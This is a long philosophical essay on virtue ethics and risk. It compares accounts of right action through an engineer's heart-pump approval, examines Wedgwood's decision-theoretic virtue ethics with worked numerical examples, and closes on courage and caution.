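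A good act can also be out of character. *Virtuous Acts, Virtuous Dispositions* (2014) considers someone who promotes another person's pleasure because he really wants to, although he does not normally have such desires. His act is virtuous if all it needs is a good desire at the time, but not if it has to come from a stable disposition. A selfish driver who for once slows down because he is worried about his passengers may therefore deserve praise, even though we learn little about how he will drive next week.

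### Two engineers and four accounts of right action

Suppose two engineers, Anna and Ben, work at different companies and must each decide whether to approve the first test of the same new heart pump in ten patients. They have the same laboratory results, the same estimate that about one patient in a hundred will suffer a serious blood clot, and the same safeguards. The patients know the danger and have consented. Both engineers approve the test, Anna because she wants to help people who would otherwise die waiting for a transplant, and Ben because he will receive a bonus if it starts this month. Suppose also that a conscientious engineer with this evidence would approve.

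Rosalind Hursthouse's account of right action is the best known in virtue ethics. Swanton (2001), in *A Virtue Ethical Account of Right Action*, calls it a "qualified agent" account and quotes two versions. In 1991 Hursthouse held that an act is right if and only if a virtuous agent would do it in the same circumstances. In 1996 she changed this to what such an agent would characteristically do, that is, when acting in character, so a good engineer who approves a test in a panic doesn't make it right by approving it. Linda Zagzebski's version is more useful for questions of permissibility. She calls an act right if a virtuously motivated person who understood the situation might do it, and a duty if such a person would do it. On both philosophers' accounts, Ben acts as rightly as Anna because his own motives don't affect whether his act is right.

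Robert Johnson has objected that Hursthouse's account misjudges people who are still trying to improve themselves, but the need for expertise is a more immediate problem for the engineers. Swanton points out that a just, brave and generous person may know nothing about medicine and so be unqualified to say what should happen in a hospital. Hursthouse could answer that a virtuous agent in this field must have the relevant knowledge or consult people who do. But nobody can consult an expert about something no human knows. Swanton imagines wise and benevolent policy makers who severely restrict genetically modified food because its dangers are still uncertain. If the dangers turn out not to exist, their caution will still have been wise, but it may have deprived people of cheaper and more plentiful food.

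Michael Slote judges an act by the agent's actual motives. *Rightness and Goodness in Agent-based Virtue Ethics* (2011) reports his view that an act is right if and only if it comes from a good motive, or at least not from a bad one, and wrong if it comes from a bad one. Anna acts rightly by this definition. Ben's case depends on which wording of Slote's view is used. Wanting a bonus isn't malicious, and this definition counts an act from a neutral motive as right. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a stricter passage in which Slote says that an insufficiently good motive also makes an act wrong. Ben would probably fail that test, particularly if he would have approved a worse pump for the same money.

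According to *Assessing Recent Agent-Based Approaches to Right Action (and More)*, perhaps the most pressing problem for agent-based theories is that people seem able to do the right thing from vicious motives and the wrong thing from virtuous ones. W. D. Ross thought that a man who pays a debt only because he fears the legal consequences does what is right, although his payment is not a morally good act. Slote partially answers the case of well-meaning fools by arguing that anyone who really wants to help will also want to find out the facts. Swanton replies that a person may be unaware of her ignorance without being arrogant about it.

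Slote's account also seems to leave Ben with no acceptable choice. If patients will die without the pump, he ought to approve the test, but he can't become a kinder man by Friday. Slote has said in reply to a similar case that a badly motivated man can always refrain from acting on his bad motive. That works when the man is about to hurt somebody, but if Ben refrains, the patients don't get the pump. *Agent-Basing, Consequences, and Realized Motives* proposes repairing the theory by requiring that a right act realise a praiseworthy motive of the agent. Anna would then act rightly only if her patients benefited, and Ben's approval would still not be right even if his patients did equally well.

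Swanton herself proposes a target-centred account. A virtue's target is roughly the kind of success it aims at, such as promoting people's welfare for beneficence or trying hard for determination. An act that hits the target of a virtue is virtuous in that respect, and it is right if it is virtuous overall. Swanton takes this from Aristotle, who pointed out that an illiterate person can put a few words together correctly by accident. Similarly, a person can do a just act without acting from a settled and just character. Brunozzi and Brys observe that on this account, at least at first glance, an act's virtue does not come even partly from anything virtuous about the agent.

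If the pump works, both engineers have hit the target of beneficence. But Swanton thinks that in some contexts the target includes the agent's attitude. She describes an aid worker who tirelessly saves lives in a famine for years but comes home depressed, resentful and unable to love anyone. Her acts in the famine were benevolent because they relieved need, but the same compulsive helping would be wrong once she is home and in analysis. Approving a test for ten strangers looks more like relieving a famine, so Ben's lack of concern probably doesn't count against his act. It might if he were sitting beside a patient and urging her to take part.

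Suppose the pump has a flaw that no one could have found, and three patients die. Swanton says that even a wise and well-motivated policy maker's policies cannot be right if they prove environmentally disastrous, and she would presumably say the same about this test. She reserves "wrong" for acts that are vicious overall, and she separates wrongness from blame, so she need not condemn Anna. But she accepts that luck can affect rightness. Athanassoulis and Ross could not accept this, since they want to judge the decision by how reasonable it was when it was made.

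Judith Jarvis Thomson also concentrates on the act. Words such as "just", "generous" and "prudent" describe acts as well as people, and for Thomson they name ways an act can be good. In *Decision-Theoretic Virtue Ethics*, Wedgwood calls this approach act-focused virtue ethics and later adds probabilities to it. On such a theory, the virtues and vices of the available acts determine what a person may do. Wedgwood gives the example of someone who could prevent one murder by killing a different innocent person. The killing would be beneficent to the person saved but unjust to the person killed, and it would be impermissible if the injustice outweighed the beneficence.

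Thomson holds that an act's external causal features, not the agent's psychology, determine how just or generous it is. Ben and Anna expose their patients to the same danger with the same consent, so the test is permissible for both or for neither. Wedgwood is inclined to agree that permissibility doesn't depend on the agent's dispositions, but he is sympathetic to the idea that an act is worse if the agent intends a bad effect. An act-focused theorist can therefore take the agent's intentions into account.

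Slote's is the only one of the four accounts on which Ben's approval of the test can be wrong, and Anna's right, simply because Ben wanted the money. Swanton's could have the same result if concern for the patients were part of the target, but it also makes the rightness of both approvals depend on how the test turns out. Hursthouse and Thomson judge the two engineers alike, but for different reasons. Hursthouse holds that the test is right because a virtuous engineer would approve it, whereas Thomson would say that a virtuous engineer approves it because it is beneficent and just.

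### The objection from motive

Thomson and T. M. Scanlon have both argued that people who let motives decide permissibility confuse the act with the agent. Applied to the two engineers, their objection goes like this:

1. Whether someone may take a risk depends on the reasons for and against taking it.
2. Facts about the situation supply those reasons, such as who might be hurt, how likely that is, what good may come of it and whether those exposed have consented. The agent's motive is not one of these facts. It shows only which of them moved her.
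3. Anna and Ben face the same facts.
4. So if Anna may approve the test, Ben may too.
5. Ben's motive can still make him blameworthy, because blame concerns how he governed himself.

Thomson supports the second premise with an example that Scanlon discusses in *Intention and Permissibility* (with Dancy). A dying patient in great pain wants a drug that will relieve the pain but also kill him. His doctor dislikes him and relishes the thought of his death. She has a serious moral fault, but it doesn't follow that she must not give him the drug, or that he has to wait for a kinder doctor.

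Scanlon's explanation is that we use moral principles in two ways. We use them before acting to decide what to do, and we can use them afterwards to assess how someone decided. Under a principle about medical tests, an engineer should consider the patients' safety and consent. If Ben considered only his bonus, we can criticise him for that, but we are criticising his deliberation. In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), Scanlon again argues that permissibility only seems to depend on the agent's reasons.

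Scanlon can also explain why the motive seems so important in Russian roulette. If five hospital patients need organs, and a sixth will die without a drug that the hospital has in stock, the doctors may not withhold the drug to use his organs. Scanlon thinks this is because the benefit to the five doesn't justify an exception to the duty to treat him, not because the doctors would intend his death. He could similarly say that a thrill doesn't justify an exception to the rule against endangering people. The player's bad motive is easy to confuse with her lack of justification, because the thrill is all she could offer in defence of the game.

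McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, defends the older view that a wrongful intention can make an otherwise permissible act impermissible. He responds to Thomson's example of a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a military site next to a children's hospital. Thomson thinks it absurd to reply that he may if he intends to destroy the site, but not if he intends to kill the children and terrorise the enemy, as though he had to examine his intentions to find out what he may do. McMahan replies that conscientious people don't examine their intentions for this purpose, since they usually form an intention only after deciding what is permissible. But a pilot who already intends to kill the children can sensibly ask whether he may drop the bombs for that reason, and McMahan's answer is no.

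Frances Kamm objects that the children have no right that the pilot act from a good motive, because the bombs do the same to them either way. McMahan thinks this would prove too much. Suppose the only way to save an innocent man from a murderer would break several of your bones, so you may let him die. It still seems that you may not shoot him yourself to preserve his organs for transplants, even though he will die either way. Most of Kamm's allies agree that killing him is worse than letting him die, so they already accept that a fact about the agent can matter when the victim is no worse off. Thomson could reply that killing a man is something the agent does, whereas a motive is only why she does it. This seems fair, but it doesn't show that motives never matter. Swanton, for example, thinks that people may call an act racist, and so wrong, because of a motive that the agent never displayed.

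Even if McMahan is right, his argument doesn't count against Ben. The terror bomber intends the children's deaths, and the roulette player at least intends to put her victim in danger, because the danger excites her. Ben doesn't want anyone to have a blood clot, and a clot wouldn't help him earn the bonus. Many people who take bad risks with others are like him. They are greedy, hurried or ambitious, but they would be glad if nobody got hurt. The man with the toaster does intend to endanger his neighbour, so McMahan might forbid him to make toast even though Smith would allow it.

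### How a bad motive can change the risk

A virtue ethicist has a better reply to the third premise, that Anna and Ben face the same facts. They do so only because the example stipulates it. Suppose that on the day before the test the flow through one of the laboratory pumps drops for a few seconds. A sensor may be faulty, or a bearing may be starting to wear. An engineer can't tell which from the reading alone and has to decide whether to investigate, and Ben will lose his bonus if he investigates.

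As with the stolen handbag, Ben can describe the same event in two ways, as a blip or as an unexplained loss of flow, and Athanassoulis and Ross would expect his description to affect what he thinks it reasonable to do. Iris Murdoch similarly argued, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that constant attention to our own needs and desires distorts our view of the world. Ben may sincerely believe that the sensor was at fault, and after the test begins he may watch the first patients less closely or be slower to stop it. His patients would then be in more danger than Anna's, even though both engineers signed the same form.

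Thomson and Scanlon could accept all of this. If Ben's greed makes the test more dangerous, it changes the facts of the situation, and those facts may make it impermissible for him to approve the test. Scanlon allows that an agent's intentions can matter because they help to predict the consequences of an act. But on this reply, Ben's motive matters as a cause and a sign of danger, and a patient who cares about it is really worried about her safety. This claim is more modest than Slote's, but it still makes character relevant before anyone has been hurt.

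How often motives distort judgement in this way is an empirical question, and Athanassoulis and Ross offer no data on it. Good motives can also distort judgement. Anna has seen patients die on the waiting list, so she may be as eager as Ben to blame the sensor, while Ben may be so afraid of a lawsuit that he checks everything twice. Aristotelians don't claim that kindness alone makes people careful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a well-meaning child often harms the people he wants to help because he doesn't know how to benefit them or misunderstands what would benefit them, and adults who make such mistakes through thoughtlessness or recklessness are culpable. Anna therefore needs practical wisdom as well as kindness, and with it she might let somebody less anxious to start the test look at the reading.

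### Can anyone use the advice?

Critics of virtue ethics have long complained that "do what a virtuous person would do" is useless advice, because people can follow it only if they already know what that is, in which case they don't need it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a student choosing between music and engineering who has to work out what Socrates would study in her circumstances.

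Hursthouse replies that each virtue and vice provides a rule, which she calls a "v-rule", such as to do what is honest or not to do what is uncharitable. The list of vices is particularly useful because it is long. Several of the terms that the encyclopedia includes apply to risk, such as "irresponsible", "incautious", "short-sighted" and "presumptuous". The gambling parent needn't imagine a moral hero to see that it would be irresponsible to bet the food money. Anna can investigate whether it would be short-sighted to skip a longer test for wear, or presumptuous to assume that surgeons elsewhere will handle the pump as well as her own colleagues do.

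V-rules also help with a problem about deliberation. Cox, in *Agent-based theories of right action*, argues that people should be able to use a moral theory permissibly when they deliberate, and that agent-based accounts fail this requirement for many motives directed at other people. If Anna approved the test because doing so would express her benevolence, for example, she would be thinking about herself when she should be thinking about the patients. Simon Keller makes the related point that a friend in hospital won't be pleased to hear that you are visiting her because a virtuous person would. The thought "that would be reckless" is better because it directs attention to the danger and the people exposed to it.

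The rules are less helpful when they conflict. The encyclopedia's list of vices also includes "unenterprising", "feeble" and "pusillanimous". One of Anna's colleagues may think it incautious to start without another month of laboratory tests, while another may think it pusillanimous to wait while patients die. Neither rule sets a limit on the acceptable chance of a clot. Someone who maximises expected value could at least calculate that limit, if she trusted her figures.

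Scanlon is in a weaker position to complain, because he thinks moral principles often can't be stated fully enough for people to apply them without judgement. They will contain qualifications such as "sufficiently important". Many rule-based moralists now agree that applying rules requires practical wisdom. But this shows only that virtue ethicists aren't alone in relying on judgement, which doesn't help Anna choose between her colleagues.

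Anna shouldn't rely on her own judgement alone, however good her character. Swanton quotes Janna Thompson's remark that it would be irrational to trust what any single individual, however virtuous, thinks is right, and suggests that a qualified agent in medical ethics needs the virtues of good dialogue. Anna should therefore talk to a statistician and a heart surgeon before she decides. If well-informed people of good character might still choose either option after such discussions, Zagzebski's definition makes both starting and waiting permissible, so whether a patient receives the pump this month may depend on which of two good engineers has to sign the form.

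## Can judgements of virtue be combined with probabilities?

One of Anna's colleagues wants another month of laboratory tests on the heart pump, and another thinks it timid to wait. They might make progress if they could agree how incautious it would be to start now, how timid it would be to wait, and how likely a clot is. Wedgwood's act-focused theory, which he calls decision-theoretic virtue ethics, would in principle let them combine these judgements into an answer.

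Wedgwood published the theory in 2025 in *Engaging Raz*, a volume in honour of the philosopher Joseph Raz. The formula and cases below come from his 2023 conference paper. There he writes that, to his knowledge, nobody had combined virtue ethics with decision theory in this way, although Skoviak (2016) had already used decision theory to analyse virtue and practical wisdom in the master's thesis *Decision Theory and Virtue Ethics*.

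### Alice and the man who may have attacked her

Wedgwood borrows his main example from the philosopher Seth Lazar. Alice can survive a lethal attack only by killing Bill, a business competitor, and using his body as a shield. She is almost certain that Bill ordered the attack. If he did, he has lost his right not to be killed in her defence, but if he didn't, she would be killing an innocent man.

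If Alice had to minimise her expected wrongness, she would multiply how wrong each act might be by the probability that it is wrong. Letting herself die is certainly not wrong, while killing Bill always has some chance of being seriously wrong, so she would have to let herself die however strong her evidence was. Under this rule, nobody could ever permissibly kill in self-defence, because nobody in real life is ever quite certain about an attacker.

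Telling her to do whatever is most likely to be right would be no better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a doctor, Jill, whose patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but she can't tell which is which. Drug A is certainly not the best of the three, yet she ought to prescribe it. If a cure is worth 100, relief 90 and death −100, drugs B and C each have an expected value of 0, and drug A has 90. Jill has to consider how bad a mistake would be as well as how likely it is.

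Consequentialists have always been able to say this. Lazar says in *Duty and Doubt* that deontologists have been slow to address risk because ordinary decision theory looks so much like consequentialist reasoning, but that decision theory's central tenets needn't put them off. Wedgwood thinks those tenets needn't put virtue ethicists off either.

### The formula

Some acts are more unjust than others, and how unjust an act is can depend on facts the agent doesn't know. Killing Bill is very unjust if he is innocent, and not unjust if he ordered the attack. Wedgwood scores each act for each vice in every situation that might be the real one, and combines the scores:

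OV(A) = Σᵢ Σ_w αᵢ Vᵢ(A, w) P(w | A)

The symbols have these meanings:

- A is an act that the agent could perform.
- w is a possible world, a complete way things might be if she performs it.
- i picks out a particular vice, such as injustice or imprudence.
- Vᵢ(A, w) is the degree to which A has that vice in world w.
- αᵢ is the weight, or importance, of that vice in the decision.
- P(w | A) is the probability of world w, given that she performs A.
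- Σᵢ and Σ_w are instructions to add up the results over all the vices and all the worlds.
- OV(A) is the act's expected overall degree of vice.

For each vice, the best available act scores zero, and the others score higher the further they fall short of it. Wedgwood doesn't insist on any list of virtues, but he suggests starting with W. D. Ross's list of duties, which includes justice, beneficence, gratitude and keeping faith. He also includes prudence, in the old sense of a reasonable concern for oneself.

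The formula resembles expected value, but it scores acts, whereas a consequentialist would score whole outcomes. Wedgwood can therefore say that killing someone is worse than letting someone die, even if the world is equally good afterwards. He can also use the probabilities that Alice's evidence supports to judge whether killing Bill is subjectively permissible, and objective chances to judge whether it is objectively permissible. If Alice killed Bill on strong evidence but he was innocent, she did something objectively wrong but isn't to blame for it.

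### Which acts are wrong?

Wedgwood thinks people can reasonably use different weights. Within limits, a generous person may give her own safety less weight than most people do. His test for whether an act is wrong therefore starts with all the acts that are best overall on at least one reasonable weighting. An act is morally wrong if and only if it is worse than every one of these acts with respect to the expected moral virtues, which include justice and beneficence but not prudence.

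It follows that an act is permissible if it is best on even one reasonable weighting, since no alternative is better on that weighting. This leaves room for heroic acts that go beyond one's duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that ordinary expected utility theory leaves little room for such acts, because it requires everyone to do what is best. On Wedgwood's theory, Alice may have most reason to give up her life if she is a saint, but she wouldn't act wrongly by defending herself.

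The test can also be too lenient. In a kind of case moral philosophers often discuss, a man can stay outside a burning house, run in and save one child, or run in at the same risk and save two. Suppose staying outside is best on the weighting that gives most importance to prudence. Saving one child is morally better than staying outside, so it isn't wrong by Wedgwood's test, even though the man could have saved the other child at no further risk to himself. Wedgwood accepts that there are such acts, which Elizabeth Harman calls permissible moral mistakes. Many people would say that leaving the second child is wrong. Egan (2023), in *Comments on Ralph Wedgwood, "Decision-Theoretic Virtue Ethics"*, asks Wedgwood to say more about why he defines wrongness this way, which seems a reasonable request given this case.

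### Ka'eo at the dartboard

Ka'eo is playing darts when a demon offers him a choice. If he stops playing, nothing happens. If he throws and hits the bullseye, 10,000 people each get a small reward. If he throws and misses, the demon kills an innocent person.

Wedgwood gives a miss 8 for injustice and 2 for failing to help the 10,000, for a total of 10. A hit scores 0. Stopping scores 2, because the 10,000 get nothing. With an even chance of hitting, throwing has an expected vice of 0.5 × 10, or 5, which is more than the 2 for stopping, so Ka'eo should stop.

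If p is his chance of hitting, throwing has an expected vice of 10(1 − p), which is less than 2 only when p is greater than 0.8. For a player who hits the bullseye 85% of the time, the expected vice is 1.5 for throwing and 2 for stopping. If all reasonable weightings agreed with these numbers, he would act wrongly by walking away, even though throwing has a 15% chance of killing somebody and he can win only small prizes for strangers. Wedgwood says only that throwing is permissible when the chance of success is extremely high, so he would presumably want a stricter threshold than his numbers give.

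The threshold also depends on how small benefits add up. If 100,000 people stood to gain and the failure to help them counted ten times as much, stopping would score 20 and a miss 28. Ka'eo ought to throw, then, whenever his chance of hitting was above about 0.29, even if he would probably cause a death. Scanlon's contractualism rules out this kind of addition. Wedgwood could also avoid it by denying that failures to help grow in proportion to the number of people, but the formula doesn't require him to.

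He adds that throwing would violate the innocent person's rights even if Ka'eo hit the bullseye, because it would expose that person to an unacceptable risk. Yet he scores the injustice of a successful throw as 0. If the exposure is itself unjust and scores 1, the threshold rises from 0.8 to about 0.89. If it scores 2, throwing is never better than stopping. Wedgwood could reply that the exposure violates the person's rights only because the throw is wrong, so the violation can't also be a reason why the throw is wrong.

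That reply causes a problem in the low-risk version of Russian roulette. Suppose again that the thrill is worth 2, the victim's death counts as 1,000,000 and the chance of killing him is one in a million. A woman who refuses to play gives up a pleasure and scores 2 for imprudence. If she plays, her expected injustice is 1. Playing is therefore better under the formula, just as it was under the calculation of expected value. Wedgwood can avoid this result by treating exposing the victim to the risk as itself an injustice, or by denying that the thrill gives her any reason to play. He does allow that some advantages count for nothing. For example, the chance to write a wittier opinion gives a judge no reason at all to find for the prosecution. But both replies require someone to recognise what is wrong with the game before choosing the numbers.

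### How much worse is it to kill an innocent person?

In the self-defence case, Wedgwood scores Alice's killing Bill at 10 for injustice if he is innocent and 0 if he is guilty. He scores her letting herself die at 10 for imprudence. Alice is 90% confident that Bill is guilty, so killing him has an expected vice of 0.1 × 10, or 1. Since this is less than 10, she has more reason to kill him than to let herself die.

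With these numbers, however, Alice would have had more reason to kill Bill than to die on almost any evidence. If q is her credence that Bill is innocent, killing him has an expected vice of 10q, which is less than the 10 for dying unless she is certain of his innocence. If she is 99% confident that he is innocent, killing him still scores 9.9. Wedgwood says that Alice may not kill Bill if her evidence gives her only low confidence that he ordered the attack, so these numbers can't be right in general.

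The example's numbers make killing an innocent person exactly as bad as losing one's own life. If it is instead k times as bad, killing Bill has an expected vice of 10kq, where q is the probability that he is innocent, and it scores better than dying only if q is less than 1/k. If k is 2, Alice may kill a man who is slightly more likely to be guilty than innocent. If k is 100, she has to be more than 99% sure that he is guilty. Her actual credence of 0.1 that Bill is innocent is low enough only if k is below 10.

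Wedgwood's second version of the case, in which Alice is a saint, implies a figure of this kind. He scores killing Bill at 9 and dying at 8. If her credence that Bill is innocent is still 0.1 and killing a guilty man still scores 0, killing an innocent one must score 90, which is a little over 11 times as bad as her own death. She would refuse to kill Bill unless the chance that he was innocent was below about 0.09.

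Suppose that reasonable people could give k any value between 5 and 50. Alice may then kill Bill if his chance of being innocent is no more than one in five, although someone who sets k at 50 would refrain if it were above one in fifty. This result seems sensible, but it depends on the limits of 5 and 50, and the formula gives no reason to prefer them to 2 and 20. Two people can therefore both use the formula correctly and still disagree about whether Alice may shoot.

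### Can virtues be measured and added up?

Wedgwood assumes that degrees of justice can be measured on an interval scale, like temperature in Celsius. On such a scale, the difference between 10 and 20 degrees equals the difference between 20 and 30, although 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10. His evidence is that people readily say whether an act falls far short of another in justice or only a little short, which suggests that they can compare the differences. They often can, but it is much less clear that these comparisons are precise or consistent enough to give every act a number, particularly when the acts are as different as skipping a laboratory test and killing a competitor.

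Even if justice can be measured in this way, it may not be right to multiply it by probabilities. The formula treats a one-in-ten chance of an injustice of 10 as being as bad as the certainty of an injustice of 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that expected utility theory doesn't by itself require people to be neutral about risk in this sense. A theorist who starts with an independent measure of how choiceworthy outcomes are may still hold that people ought to be averse to risk when they use it. Wedgwood measures justice independently, by comparing differences, so he needs a further argument for risk neutrality.

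He also assumes, for simplicity, that the scores for different vices can be added, and defends this elsewhere. When someone could save one person only by killing another, Thomson and Philippa Foot would say that justice cancels the reason to save, whereas Wedgwood holds that justice outweighs it. This disagreement doesn't affect what the person should do when there is only one life to save. But an outweighed reason can prevail if enough is added to it, so on Wedgwood's theory there should be some number of lives for which it is right to kill an innocent person. Egan raises the more general possibility that one virtue should never be sacrificed for any amount of another, a priority that no finite weight can represent.

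Ross, whose list Wedgwood borrows, might have objected to the whole procedure, since he denied that his principles could be ordered into a decision procedure (Ferkany 2023). In a doctoral dissertation at the University of Chicago, Loveless defends a virtue theory on which each virtue forbids certain acts and an act is right only if it conflicts with no virtue. No amount of beneficence could then make up for an injustice. But applying this theory to risk raises Nozick's question again, because we need to know whether a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone is already unjust, in which case nobody may drive.

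Wedgwood avoids that problem by bounding the weights of the virtues. He says it is unreasonable to neglect justice or prudence altogether, or to make one virtue infinitely more important than the rest. This explains why it is permissible to drive, and it seems right about ordinary risks, which people trade against convenience every day.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous harm

In another of Wedgwood's cases, a man called Abaddon wrongly believes that terrorists will kill his brother unless he sets off a bomb in a marketplace, which would kill twenty people. Shamira can shoot him first, but his mind is indeterministic, so there is only a chance, and no fact, about what he would do if she didn't. Shooting him scores 8 for injustice. If she does nothing and the bomb goes off, she scores 20 for failing to protect the twenty. If there is an even chance that he would set it off, doing nothing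 has an expected vice of 10, so she should shoot. She ought to hold back only if the chance is below 0.4.

This looks less reasonable with a bigger bomb. Wedgwood counts each life lost in this example as one unit of vice. Suppose Abaddon's bomb would kill all eight billion people on Earth, but the chance of him setting it off is only one in 500 million. Doing nothing then has an expected vice of 16. Shooting Abaddon should now count as a worse injustice than before, because he is almost certainly harmless. But even if shooting him scores 15, Shamira should still do it on Wedgwood's approach, because 15 is less than 16.

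Wedgwood's bounds don't prevent this, because they limit the weights but not the degrees of vice. They make it harder to avoid, because a reasonable person must give beneficence some weight, and any weight above zero will produce the same result if enough lives are at stake.

He could put a ceiling on how bad a failure of beneficence can be. If the worst possible failure scored 1,000, a chance of one in 500 million would add almost nothing, and Abaddon would be safe. But a failure that led to eight billion deaths would then score no worse than one that led to a thousand. Or he could ignore very small probabilities, but then he would have to say how small, and Nozick found no good reason for any particular figure. A cut-off also conflicts with an axiom that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls continuity, on which a very slight change in the probabilities shouldn't make an impermissible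 act permissible.

The encyclopedia treats this as a difficulty for consequentialists and non-consequentialists alike, since a tiny chance of breaking a very weighty moral constraint can also dominate the decisions of someone who believes in such constraints. So it isn't a special objection to virtue ethics, though it is a reason to doubt that moving from outcomes to virtues would avoid the problem. Athanassoulis and Ross say that people should almost never risk certain catastrophes. This gives Shamira no number that could mislead her, but it also doesn't tell her whether her case is one of the exceptions.

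### What if nobody knows the probability?

So far the probabilities have been stipulated. Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, argues that outside philosophers' examples, conscientious people often can't find out what the probabilities are. She objects to any principle that makes permissibility depend on the size of the risk an individual imposes. She discusses utilitarians and deontologists but expects her argument to apply to other theories, and Wedgwood's formula does need these probabilities.

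In her example, the owner of a Pit Bull called Faustus wants to know how likely an hour's walk is to end in an accident. From national figures he calculates a probability of 0.00000137. This doesn't take into account that Faustus belongs to a breed people consider dangerous and lives in a crowded city or, on the other hand, that he is good-natured, is nearly always on a leash, and has an experienced owner.

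The owner could look for more data, but he would need a good grasp of statistics and a lot of time, and he would have to do the same for every other risky thing he does. He could guess, multiplying by ten for the breed and by two for the city, then dividing by five for his experience, by two for the dog's temper and by two again for the leash. These corrections cancel out, leaving him with 0.00000137 again. If the breed actually makes an accident a thousand times more likely, his estimate is too low by a factor of a hundred. He could also keep the national average, but it is based on other people's dogs.

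Burri then argues that lack of time is not the only problem. Even an ideal reasoner who is expert in statistics would usually think that more factors were relevant than she could quantify from the available evidence. She would refuse to give a number, and so, on Burri's understanding of probability, there is often no probability at all. If permissibility depended on probabilities, there would often be no fact about whether people may walk their dogs, which is hard to believe.

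Wedgwood can partly answer this, because he may not need an exact figure. Burri herself describes Lisa, an experienced handler in the countryside who keeps a friendly Labrador on a leash. Everything about Lisa's situation makes her safer than average, so if the average risk is acceptable, hers is too. Similarly, if Ka'eo knows only that his chance of hitting the bullseye is between 0.3 and 0.6, he still knows that it is below 0.8. The answer fails when the range of probabilities includes the threshold, and the threshold is also a range because a range of weights is reasonable. This may often happen with new technologies, because there is no long record of similar cases to start from.

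Burri still thinks moral principles should use averages, while recognising that these won't fit anyone's situation exactly. She thinks people may need to supplement them with considerations they can't quantify. A virtue ethicist would add that a good owner keeps Faustus on the leash without first finding out how much safer the leash makes him.

Sometimes the choice itself is evidence about the risk. Suppose a surgeon can't tell how tired he is. He is tired on half of all days, but on 80% of the days when he chooses to operate. Operating scores 10 if he is tired and 0 if he is not, while postponing scores 6, and lower scores are better. Wedgwood's formula uses the probability that he is tired given that he operates, so operating scores 8 and he should postpone. But choosing to operate doesn't make him tired. If he uses the plain probability of one half, operating scores 5 and he should go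 ahead. Decision theorists already dispute which probability to use, and Egan suspects the same dispute will arise for Wedgwood's theory. Some philosophers complain that following the first method means avoiding bad news when people should be trying to bring about good results.

### Is this still a theory about character?

Wedgwood says that when a wicked person does a just act because it happens to suit his plans, the act has "abstract" virtue but doesn't manifest a virtuous disposition. A theory of permissibility could use abstract virtue, the dispositions the agent manifests, or both. Wedgwood is inclined to use abstract virtue alone. If he does, Anna and Ben get the same score for approving the heart pump, and Ben's interest in his bonus isn't part of the calculation.

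Egan asks whether the framework is specific to virtue, since it would work equally well for any values that can conflict. One could replace injustice and imprudence with infringed rights and lost welfare without changing the mathematics. *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions* (2010) raises a related worry about fitting non-consequentialist theories into decision theory. Even if the model gives the right answers, it may leave out the motivation for those theories and misrepresent how their adherents think.

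The second part of this worry is less serious for Wedgwood. As *What Would Lewis Do?* observes, rational people needn't think of themselves as choosing the option with the higher expected value, as long as their behaviour fits that description in the right way. Anna can think about her patients and still choose as the formula recommends. But a virtue ethicist such as Athanassoulis wants to know why someone took a risk, and Ben's score doesn't help with that.

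Character does still affect the weights. Wedgwood holds that whether Alice has most reason to shoot or to die depends, within reasonable limits, on how much she cares about her own life compared with Bill's rights, and a saint differs from an ordinary decent person in this. He doesn't say how to find those limits. An Aristotelian would probably leave them to the judgement of someone with practical wisdom, in which case Anna's colleagues would need her advice before they could start calculating.

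## Which traits make a good risk-taker, and how are they acquired?

Athanassoulis and Ross, like Anna's colleagues, rely on someone with good judgement to tell reasonable risks from unreasonable ones. Unless we can describe that person, "a person of practical wisdom" is only a name for whoever judges risks correctly. Aristotle and his modern followers describe the person's traits and offer a theory of how others could acquire them.

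### Courage and its imitations

It isn't always brave to face a lion or cowardly to run from one. In *A Virtue Ethical Account of Making Decisions about Risk*, Athanassoulis and Ross compare someone who runs into a zoo's lion enclosure to impress friends with someone who stands her ground against a lion so that her children can escape. The lions may be equally dangerous but, as with the repairman and the apprentice, only one person has a reason worth the danger.

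Courage takes more than a willingness to face danger, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. People who confuse the two have to admit that courage makes a desperado more harmful than a timid criminal, which is odd if courage is a virtue. Generous or compassionate impulses without practical wisdom are only what Aristotle calls natural virtue, an early form of full virtue, and a fearless temperament without practical wisdom is no more than that.

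Aristotle also describes several conditions that look like courage. Professional soldiers stand firm because they know from experience which alarms are false, but they run when the danger becomes too much for them. Optimists are confident because they have often won before. Other people don't know they are in danger. All of them may behave as a brave person would until something unexpected happens, so a long run of boldness and success is poor evidence of courage.

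Aristotle's account of courage is mainly about soldiers, who risk their own lives. When a decision puts other people at risk instead, the person making it may have nothing to be brave about. A director who approves a dangerous drilling method from her office isn't courageous, although her colleagues may call her bold. She would need more courage to tell the shareholders that the well will open a year late.

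### Caution, justice and care

Economists call someone risk-averse if she would rather have £50 for certain than an even chance of £100 or nothing. Risk aversion is a preference among gambles, whereas caution is a way of acting. A cautious person looks for what could go wrong, gives it proper weight, takes precautions and pays attention while she acts. A mountaineer who tests the snow, carries a rope and turns back when the weather changes may be very cautious on a peak that a risk-averse person would never attempt. A man who drives all night without sleep because he is too nervous to fly avoids one risk but carelessly takes a larger one.

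People make many choices without deliberating, and a habit of checking will protect them when they do. This is a reason to name caution as a separate virtue, though one could object that practical wisdom already covers it and that naming it separately biases people towards safety. People still need judgement to see when checking has turned into timidity.

"Prudence" used to be the usual English word for practical wisdom. It now more often means looking after one's own future, which is roughly how Wedgwood uses it. A good risk-taker needs prudence in both senses, and practical wisdom comes only with experience. According to the encyclopedia, adolescents are notoriously clueless about the likely consequences of their actions, and virtuous people could hardly avoid being reckless if they ignored consequences. So virtue ethicists can care about both character and results.

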